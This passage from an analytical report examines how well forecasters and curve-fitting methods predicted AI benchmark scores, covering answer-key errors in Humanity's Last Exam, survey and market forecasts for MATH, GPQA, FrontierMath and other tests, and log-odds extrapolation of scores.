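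In the second stage, the reviewers repaired flawed questions where they could, while trying to preserve what each one tested. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that where the original question or answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the repaired version. Repairing such errors would add 3 to 4 points to a model's total score if they affect a tenth of the exam, and 7.5 to 10 points if they affect a quarter. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because models helped with the checking and the repaired answers could be biased towards those that models tend to give.

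The paper also found that a model's confidence was strongly related to whether a question contained an error, so confidence might help reviewers find suspect questions. The dashboard also uses HLE to test overconfidence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, by comparing how sure a model says it is with how often it is right. Errors in the answer key distort this measurement, because a model that confidently gives the correct answer to a question with a wrong key will count as overconfident.

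The ceiling depends mostly on whether chemistry and biology are unusually bad:

| Share of wrong answers | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|
| 30% in chemistry and biology, none elsewhere | 95% |
| 10% in every subject | 90% |
| 30% in every subject | 70% |

Lucky guesses would raise the last figure by about 1.5 points at most, since only a quarter of the questions are multiple choice and those have at least five options. Fable 5.2's 74.2% is above even that higher figure. The simplest explanation is that fewer than 30% of the answers are wrong overall. Fable 5.2 might also have found some official answers online, or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. Live Science puts human experts' scores in their own fields at about 90%, which also suggests a ceiling well above 70%.

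A reasonable range for the ceiling is therefore about 75% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether Fable 5.2 is close to the ceiling or still 20 points below it.

### Forecasts of 85%, 95% and full marks

In April 2025, the dozen traders in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* estimated a 26% chance that a model would reach 85% before 2026 and a 27% chance that one would first do so during 2026. Their median date was about 20 November 2026. By then the best score was 74.2% with tools, 11 points short of 85%. The timing error can't be calculated until a model reaches 85%, and if the ceiling is at the lower end of the range, no model ever will.

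Five traders in Manifold's *Before what year will AI achieve 95% or higher score* were more cautious. In July 2025 they gave an 8% chance of a score of 95% or higher before 2027, and their median date was January 2029. The two medians are more than two years apart for thresholds that differ by ten points, which suggests that traders expected slow progress on the last part of the exam. But with so few traders and prices from different months, the gap could also just reflect different people betting.

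Neither market offered "never" as an answer, and the last date in both was 1 January 2035. A trader who thought errors in the answer key made a score of 95% impossible had no matching answer to buy. The prices for the listed dates still had to add up to about 100%, so the market on 95% could show when traders expected that score but not whether they thought it was possible.

The boldest forecast came in March 2026, when Donaldson (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence ready to score full marks* that researchers at Scale AI predicted AI could get full marks in about twelve months. At the time, Google's Gemini had 45.9%.

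It isn't clear that anyone at Scale AI said exactly this. Asianet Newsable also drew on the *Daily Mail*'s coverage, but described the prediction as AI outperforming the most knowledgeable professionals within a year. That is a far easier target, since no single person could come close to full marks in a hundred subjects. Neither report quotes a Scale AI researcher giving a date. Calvin Zhang, the company's research lead, praised the "insane progress" of recent years. Kate Olszewska, a product manager at Google DeepMind, said "I think we could get to it pretty quickly" if developers cared about nothing else.

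Taken literally, the forecast runs until the end of March 2027 and will almost certainly fail. The best score with tools rose from 55.0% in February 2026 to 74.2% in November, about two points a month. To reach 100% by the deadline, models would have to improve by more than five points a month. They would also have to give the wrong answer to every question whose answer key is wrong, and more knowledge would not help them do that.

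### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded to the errors with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that they cleaned and updated with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge questions, with a separate score for each. The separate scores should show whether a new model reasons better or just knows more facts, which the original total could not show.

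Despite the similar name, HLE-Diamond's questions were corrected as well as selected, whereas Rein and colleagues only selected questions for GPQA Diamond. HLE-Diamond's ceiling should therefore be higher than the original exam's, but an independent check is needed to show by how much.

The share of questions with images also rose, from about 14% to 27% (272 of 1,000). This matters most for models that cannot read images, because Artificial Analysis gives them only the text of those questions and still grades them on all 1,000. Such a model can hardly score above 73%.

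Scores on the smaller set are also less precise. At a score of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.9 on 2,500 questions. Two models' scores need to differ by about 4 points, instead of 2.5, before we can be reasonably confident that the higher-scoring model is better.

The main drawback for forecasters is that scores on the two versions are not comparable. All the HLE forecasts described here refer to the original exam, so a score of 85% on HLE-Diamond would not settle a bet about reaching 85% on the original.

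## Whether forecasters systematically underestimated progress

Forecasters greatly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU, underestimated GPQA scores by less, and then predicted higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) than models achieved without tools. The errors changed direction, so forecasters did not have a constant bias. In the table, errors are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that forecasters expected too little progress. For HLE at the end of 2025, the table gives the result without tools first, then the result with tools.

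| Who | When made | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | −38 |
| Hypermind | 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10 |
| Hypermind | 2021 | Video recognition, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2 |
| Hypermind | 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | +4 |
| Hypermind | 2021 | MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | −49 |
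| Hypermind | 2021 | MATH, June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | −43 or worse |
| Hypermind | July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | −14 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 7% to 20% chance of such high scores | reached | too low |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | GPQA to "fall" | next generation or two | passed 80% in December 2024 | not measurable |
| Manifold | about August 2024 | GPQA Diamond, end of 2024 | about 74% | 87.7% | −14 |
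| Metaculus, closing forecast | December 2024 | GPQA Diamond, end of 2024 | 87.6% | 87.7% | 0 |
| HLE's makers | January 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | 50% "plausible" | 38.3% / 53.0% | +12 / −3 |
| Metaculus, 14 forecasters | spring 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | 64.6% | 38.3% / 53.0% | +26 / +12 |
| Manifold, thresholds | May 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | about 53% | 38.3% / 53.0% | +15 / 0 |
| Manifold, ranges | May 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | about 44% | 38.3% / 53.0% | +6 / −9 |
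| Manifold, ranges | August 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | about 53% | 38.3% / 53.0% | +15 / 0 |
| Metaculus, 60 forecasters | late 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | 50.1% | 38.3% / 53.0% | +12 / −3 |
| @chatgpt21 | 2025 | HLE, end of 2025 | 75% | 38.3% / 53.0% | +37 / +22 |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | GPQA Diamond, end of 2025 | 92.8% | 92.4% | 0 |
| Manifold | April 2025 | 85% on HLE | November 2026 | not yet reached | date too early |
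| Metaculus | November 2025 | GPQA Diamond, end of 2026 | 98.1% | 96.3% so far | open |
| Good Judgment Open | February 2026 | HLE, 18 December 2026 | about 59% | | open |

The tally below covers the rows with a final score error and counts a forecast within five points as about right. It omits the closing forecast on GPQA, which was made after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

| Forecasts made in | Too low | About right | Too high |
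|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025, HLE judged without tools | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| 2025, HLE judged with tools | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Timing errors also reversed direction and became much smaller. Models reached 50% on MATH three years before forecasters expected and 74% on GPQA Diamond three and a half months early. They reached 50% on HLE without tools at most about five months after the date its makers had thought plausible.

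These counts overstate the strength of the evidence. All five misses from 2021 and 2022 concern MATH and MMLU, and the same wave of language models broke both records. The seven HLE forecasts share a single outcome, and the forecasters could read one another's numbers. The whole table covers perhaps four separate events: the language models of 2022 and 2023, the two vision tests, GPQA in 2024 and HLE in 2025. The markets are weak evidence on their own, since the GPQA price comes from one trader's memory and the HLE markets had between 55 and 77 traders betting play money.

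Forecasts that underestimated progress also get more attention than those that overestimated it or were accurate. On elifland's Metaculus question about the QuALITY reading test, even the crowd's closing forecast of 80.6 was 11 points above the result of 69.7, but this miss is little known. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for the same test were too low, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites them as evidence that experts underestimate benchmark progress. Nobody seems to have reviewed the accurate 92.8% forecast for GPQA Diamond.

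### A survey of 421 people about 2025

A better test would ask many people about several benchmarks at once, with the questions and the deadline fixed in advance. The website AI Digest ran such a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people took part, though they could skip questions. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

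| Test | Content | Record given at first | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

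RE-Bench gives 0 for the starting code and 1 for a strong reference solution, so a model can score above 1. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact. Of the other three, one was too high and two were too low. On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecasts implied an average gain of 33 points, and the actual average was 40. The forecasters expected very fast progress that year and mildly underestimated it.

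Part of the error in the Cybench forecast came from an outdated starting score. The survey gave the record as 35%, but the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Adding the 27-point gain that respondents expected to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Another cause was that some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

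On SWE-bench Verified, the starting score was too high instead. OpenAI announced 71.7% for o3 during the survey, and Epoch AI lists this as the updated record. AI Digest later rejected the figure because it took the best of five attempts, and put the valid record for December at 62%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, also started from 72%. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives the best actual score as 74.5%.

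The outcomes are also somewhat uncertain. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI first reported the benchmark's year-end result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors in 42% of that test's problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a score of 40.7% would have meant solving about 70% of the sound problems. The real figure was probably lower, because some errors must have been harmless. Still, forecasters who predicted the score correctly may have misjudged how good models were at mathematics.

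Respondents could add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That is almost exactly the intended 80%, and much better than in 2021, when two of four 90% ranges missed. But fewer than four in ten respondents gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

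The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. In the older Metaculus questions that Prieto analysed, benchmarks had beaten expectations while economic measures had fallen slightly short. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, showed the reverse pattern even more clearly than the group did, being too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and predicting only about $17 billion in revenue.

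### The same question before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reports that 138 forecasters responded before the announcement and 275 after it. Comparing the two groups shows how much a single model can change a forecast's apparent bias.

The largest change was on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before o3 was announced was around 30 points below the final result, which makes it about 11%. The median afterwards was around 10 points too high, or about 51%. With o3, the record had passed the earlier median forecast for 2025 before that year began.

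The survey's most striking success, its combined median of 40% on FrontierMath, is therefore partly an accident of its dates. About a third of the respondents answered early, and nearly all of them probably gave less than 40%, so only a quarter of the later respondents fell below the overall median. The forecast would have been too low if the survey had closed before o3, and too high if it had opened a few weeks later.

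The later group was wrong mainly about the starting point. It started from OpenAI's own measurement of o3, but Epoch AI's tests decided the final result, and o3 never scored above 18.7% on those. The group expected a rise of about 26 points from OpenAI's figure, and the record in Epoch AI's measurements rose by 22.

A smaller group reacted much more strongly. By February 2025, the first 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, 25 points above the result. Even their 25th percentile, 52.0%, was too high. The latest Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. The Metaculus median for HLE also started high, soon after OpenAI's deep research came out, and then fell.

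Epoch AI's reviewer describes making a similar mistake. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so the reviewer thought a model that could do most graduate problems would probably score near 75%. But these levels did not separate the problems models could solve from those they couldn't. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument and still fail an easier one.

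### Experts who expected to wait until 2030

Biologists and biosecurity experts made a much larger error in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 such experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most participants expected it to take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot virology experiments.

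The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that o3 could match that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical timing error was therefore more than five years, compared with three on MATH. The participants may have misjudged existing models as well as future ones. *AI and biological risk*, a post on LessWrong, reports that models outperform 94% of expert virologists on questions in the virologists' own areas, which left a whole team as the only remaining human benchmark.

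The error mattered for the study's main subject, the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of one killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The condition for the higher estimate was about to be met, years before most of the experts expected.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical laboratory work. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices attempted three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the results:

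| Share completing all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

Part of the error was that forecasters overestimated how well novices would do without AI. But they also expected AI to more than double the success rate, and it made no significant difference. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with AI, compared with 16% among superforecasters. So the specialists, who had greatly underestimated how well AI would do on a written test in their field, also greatly overestimated how much the same kind of model would help a beginner in the lab.

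### An expert panel that was still too low

The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly panel of 339 experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert expected models to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with 50% for the median member of the public. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90%. By the end of 2025 the record was already 40.7%, and in January 2026 Cotra expected it to reach about 80% within the year.

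One of the panel's forecasts proved too low almost immediately. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

The miss is less dramatic when counted in problems. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard section had only 15. The leading models had each solved one when the experts made their forecasts, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points. The maintainers also change the problems regularly, and the forecasting question uses the highest score to date,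 so an easy batch can raise the result permanently.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the increase that experts had expected by the end of the year had already happened.

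People who follow AI very closely were also somewhat too cautious about 2026. In January, Cotra listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance each of being able to do by December, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance each. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's review from August, estimates that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. By then AI had probably done three of the likely tasks, including solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and one of the unlikely ones, at least in spirit. The forecasts implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace. One more success than expected is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too cautious, and Cotra notes that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI.

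### What could have changed the sign

Forecasters learned from the early misses, but unevenly. Some respondents to the 2025 survey argued that benchmark scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, as MATH scores clearly had. Superforecasters were more cautious about AI than domain experts in 2022, but in 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The virology and programming forecasts were still far too low, even after years of published reviews describing this tendency in such forecasts.

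Forecasters may also correct for the last error they saw, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern. After HLE scores fell short of many forecasts in 2025, the first forecasters on Good Judgment Open expected slower progress in 2026, and they seem to have been too cautious. Cotra was too optimistic about benchmarks in 2025 and then too cautious about several kinds of task in 2026.

Who answers seems to matter at least as much. AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of its respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The institute's expert panel is far more conservative, with a median date of 2050 for a somewhat similar milestone, assuming it comes this century. AI Digest's respondents were roughly right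 about benchmarks, while the panel's forecasts were too low. Many of the volunteer HLE forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold probably resemble AI Digest's respondents more than the panel, which would help explain why they erred in the opposite direction from the panel.

Epoch AI's findings from AI Digest's survey weaken this explanation. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference between their scores could easily be chance. Some of the gap between the survey and the panel may also come from their questions, which covered different tests and dates.

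The timing of new training methods explains more of the record. People expect the recent pace of progress to continue, so their forecasts tend to be too low shortly before a jump and too high shortly after one. Forecasts were too low for MATH before Minerva, GPQA before o1 and FrontierMath before o3. After o3 and deep research, they were too high for FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and HLE without tools. As exceptions to this pattern, Cotra's forecasts were mostly too high even though they came a week before o3, and the Cybench and OSWorld medians were too low even though most respondents answered after o3.

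Sudden jumps in scores can also make a sound forecaster look biased. Suppose the best score on a test is 10%, and there is a 30% chance that a new method will raise it to 50% within a year. Otherwise it will reach 15%, so 15% is the correct median forecast. Over ten such tests, the forecaster will be right on about seven and 35 points too low on about three, and averaging the errors will make it look as if forecasters underestimate progress. Forecasters can account for possible jumps by giving a range that extends well above the median. The 2021 forecasts for MATH lacked such a range.

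Shorter horizons explain only part of the change in forecast errors. The 2021 contest's forecasts for June 2022 and AI Digest's forecasts for the end of 2025 both looked about a year ahead. The average absolute error was 13.5 points on the contest's four tests and 10 points on AI Digest's four percentage tests. Without MATH, the contest's error drops to 5.5 points, lower than that of the AI Digest survey, which has a reputation for accuracy. Long horizons did produce the errors of several years on MATH, virology and programming. But while a shorter horizon should make errors smaller, it doesn't explain why they would change sign.

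The record HLE score without tools rose by about three points a month in 2025 and at about the same pace until June 2026. Because of the way HLE's makers chose their questions, steady improvement in models would have raised scores slowly at first and faster later, which didn't happen. Many of the questions require several things at once, such as an obscure fact, a correct reading of an image and a long calculation, and a model gets no credit for managing two of the three. A model that succeeds at each of three steps 40% of the time answers about 6% of such questions. At 60% per step it answers 22%, and at 80% it answers 51%.

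HLE was also not unusually resistant compared with other tests. These are the gains during 2025, counting from the records that AI Digest gave when its survey opened and from o1's score on HLE:

| Test | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26 |
| HLE without tools | 30 |
| FrontierMath | 39 |
| HLE with tools | 45 |
| Cybench | 47 |
| OSWorld | 48 |

For the first Metaculus median of 64.6% to be right, HLE scores had to rise 57 points from o1's 8.0%. That is more than scores on any test in the table rose that year, with or without tools. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, though, and SWE-bench Verified had less room to rise.

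## Predicting saturation by fitting curves to past scores

The forecasts described so far came from people's judgement. Another method is to fit a curve to a test's past scores over time and extend it to a later date. Anyone can do this in a few minutes without relying on who happens to answer a survey, but the result depends on which scores are included and what shape of curve is used. For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), reasonable-looking choices give forecasts for November 2026 that range from about 70% to almost 100%.

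### Log-odds

Scores can't rise in a straight line forever, because they stop at 100%. Many follow a roughly S-shaped curve instead. They stay low while nearly every question is too hard, climb quickly once models are close to solving many questions, and level off when only the hardest questions remain. The usual formula for this curve is the logistic function, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers, *t* is time, *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets the speed.

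A straight line is easier to fit and extend than an S-curve, so forecasters first convert each score to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of questions answered correctly. If scores follow a logistic curve over time *t*, their log-odds follow a straight line, *a* + *bt*. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1, 88% becomes 2 and 95% becomes 3, so going from 88% to 95% takes as long as going from 50% to 73%. Near the top of the scale, a steady rise in log-odds halves the share of wrong answers at regular intervals.

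For a test with a ceiling *L* below 100%, forecasters replace *p* with *p*/*L*, and the curve levels off at *L*. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor *g*, the score from guessing, so the share to convert becomes (*p* − *g*)/(*L* − *g*). On GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, a model that scores 38% is 17% of the way from guessing to full marks.

### Extending HLE's scores to November 2026

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on HLE in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.2% in November, both without tools. In log-odds, the record rose from −2.44 to −0.52, or 0.192 a month. Twelve more months at that pace would add 2.30 and bring it to 1.78, or 86%, in November 2026. Wizwand lists the 37.2% score for Gemini 3 Pro; using the 38.3% measured by HLE's makers would raise the forecast by about a point.

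With a ceiling of 85%, the log-odds of *p*/*L* rise from −2.26 to −0.25. Extrapolating another twelve months gives 2.17, which corresponds to 90% of the ceiling, or a score of 76%. The ceiling is an assumption. Given the evidence on flawed questions, it could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%, and those two values give forecasts of 69% and 83%.

The best score in November 2026 was 74.2%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced for Fable 5.2. That looks like a near-perfect result for the curve with the 85% ceiling. However, Fable 5.2 used tools and the two models behind the forecast did not. R&D World (2026) gives scores both ways for four models of spring 2026:

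| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |

If tools helped Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, it would score about 63% to 69% without them. That is slightly higher than an estimate based on the larger gaps of 2025. In that case, the forecast of 76% would have been 8 to 13 points too high, and the one of 86% would have been 17 to 22 points too high.

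By these figures, models without tools first passed 50% after mid-February and no later than 7 April, when Mythos Preview came out. The makers' "plausible" date of the end of 2025 was therefore at most a little over three months early.

The comparison is cleaner for the earlier months of 2026, because actual scores without tools exist for them. The table also includes a straight line fitted to the unconverted percentages.

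| Month in 2026 | Line through percentages | Log-odds, no ceiling | Log-odds, 85% ceiling | Best score without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 46% | 51% | 50% | 48.4% |
| April | 52% | 61% | 58% | 56.8% |
| June | 58% | 69% | 65% | 59.0% |
| November | 72% | 86% | 76% | perhaps 63% to 69% |

All three methods predicted scores well for the first five months. The log-odds line without a ceiling then rose too quickly and was 10 points too high by June. Over the three dates with known scores, the curve with a ceiling and the unconverted line were each off by about 3 points on average. The added complexity of an S-shape didn't improve the forecasts for HLE, where scores rose by roughly three points a month throughout.

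### Choosing a different second point

The forecast depends heavily on the second score. The next table keeps o1's 8.0% as the starting point and changes only the other one.

| Second point | Tools | November 2026, no ceiling | November 2026, 85% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, 18.8% | no | 99% | 84% |
| July 2025, 24.5% | no | 92% | 80% |
| July 2025, 44.4% | yes | over 99% | 85% |
| August 2025, 25.3% | no | 86% | 76% |
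| November 2025, 37.2% | no | 86% | 76% |
| November 2025, 45.8% | yes | 93% | 81% |

The 85% ceiling makes the forecasts look more stable than they are. Most of the forecasts in the last column are close together because none can exceed it, and if the ceiling is wrong, they will all be wrong.

The rows with tools start from a model without tools and end with one that had them, so they wrongly count the jump between the two as progress over time. A fairer line starts from deep research's 26.6% in February 2025 and runs through Gemini 3 Pro's 45.8% with tools that November. Without a ceiling, it gives 72% for November 2026, only two points below Fable 5.2's score. It was less accurate for April 2026, giving 57%, while Zoom's leaderboard lists Mythos Preview at 64.7% that month.

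Even this version depends heavily on which score is used as the second point. Waiting six weeks to use the 53.0% that Zoom's system scored at the end of December 2025 would have changed the forecast for November 2026 by eight points, to 80%.

The assumed ceiling changes forecast dates even more than forecast scores. Using the two scores without tools, the line with no ceiling reaches 80% in September 2026, the curve with a ceiling of 85% reaches it in February 2027, and a curve with a ceiling of 80% or lower never does. Saturation happens on the flat part of the curve, where a small change in the assumed ceiling can add months or years to the forecast.

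### Testing the methods on older scores

Fitting a curve to only two points is a poor test of the method. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) systematically compared six methods using back-tests, in which they fitted each method to early data and checked its predictions against later results that were already known.

Their one-step methods use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's test score directly from its release date or the computing power used to train it. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert that measure into a test score with an S-shaped curve. The measure is either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers, or a single factor that captures most of what a model's scores on different tests have in common.

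The extra step helps because a test's own history has few useful points. Scores near the bottom or top of the scale are weak evidence of how fast models are improving. A general measure can keep rising for years, and every model with a rating adds evidence of how ratings relate to test scores.

For the back-test, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models with scores on six tests, including GPQA, into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the root mean square error for leading models, in percentage points. This measure of typical error gives extra weight to large misses.

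| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Two steps, through Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Two steps, through the common factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting a general measure first improved forecasts based on release date. The results are noisy because each group contained only a few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months. The back-test is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

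The study is even weaker evidence about GPQA. The 38 models had openly available weights, and their GPQA scores in the study's data run only from about 23% to 38%, close to the level of guessing. An average error of 8 points across the six tests would be more than half of that range. The curves also ran from 0% to 100%, which made no allowance for guessing. The study therefore could not have shown how quickly scores would rise once models passed 40%.

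Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of longer tasks. They chose Arena ratings over the slightly more accurate common factor because nearly all leading models had one. AI Digest's survey asked about the same three tests at nearly the same time, so the curves can be set beside its respondents' medians:

| Test | Curve forecast | Survey median | Result at the end of 2025 |
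|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench had the same faults as the survey medians but were slightly more accurate. On RE-Bench, the survey was almost exactly right but the curve forecast was far too low, partly because it used scores from METR, which had made little effort to get the best out of each model. For the other two tests, Pimpale and colleagues could add the best results from public leaderboards. When they used only their own simple software around the models, their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 54% instead of 87%.

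The forecast gave December 2026 as the likely date for a score of 1, the expert level, on RE-Bench. Models reached that score at least a year earlier. The 95% range, August 2025 to May 2033, did include the actual date, but a range of nearly eight years is too wide to be a strong test of the forecast.

The study warned that its forecasts might be too cautious because almost all of its data came from models that predated o1-style reasoning. They were too cautious for Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for SWE-bench Verified.

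### One scale for models and tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a general measure of model ability from test scores alone. It gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A model's expected score is the logistic function of *α*(*C* − *D*), so a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the smaller the range of ability over which scores go from low to high.

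This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

In one check of the scale, on tests with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. On tests with more than 25, it accounted for 71%. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the check shows that one number describes a model fairly well, but it doesn't show that the number predicts future scores.

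Ho and colleagues ran a harder check using METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. They fitted the relationship between ability and task length on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Their ability estimates, which combine many tests, explained 85% of the variation in task length, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 62% across 18 individual tests.

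The leading models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This trend gives some justification for fitting straight lines to log-odds, because if ability rises steadily, the formula implies that the log-odds on every test also rise steadily, at *α* times 0.55 a year.

Ho and colleagues don't include HLE in their list of tests, but the same reasoning applies to it. The log-odds of HLE scores without tools rose at a rate of 2.30 a year during 2025, which would imply a slope of about 4.2. Scores on a test with that slope rise from 10% to 90% in just under two years. If the slope is fixed and only the general trend varies within its 95% range, the predicted score for November 2026 is between 80% and 91%. Models without tools almost certainly scored well below that, so uncertainty about the general trend can't explain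 the miss, which comes from how HLE scores relate to general ability.

The scale is weakest for new tests. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because hardly any model has done well on them yet and scores near zero barely constrain the estimate. Forecasts for a new test would therefore tend to predict saturation too late. By the time there are enough good scores to correct the estimate, models may already be well on their way to saturating the test.

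The trend may also have changed. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with ability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. They are cautious about this because their procedure also detected a break in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Forecasters still have to choose whether to fit a line to all the data or only to the recent part, which gives a much steeper line if the break is real.

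Epoch AI maintains a live version of the scale with different units. It puts GPT-5 at 150 (range 147 to 156) and Claude Opus 4.7, released eight months later, at 156 (range 153 to 164). The ranges overlap, so even many tests together measure eight months of progress rather imprecisely.

### A ceiling of 92% on GPQA Diamond

A forecaster can estimate the ceiling as part of the curve fit instead of assuming one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for GPQA Diamond, using scores recorded up to December 2025, and the fitted curve levels off at 92%.

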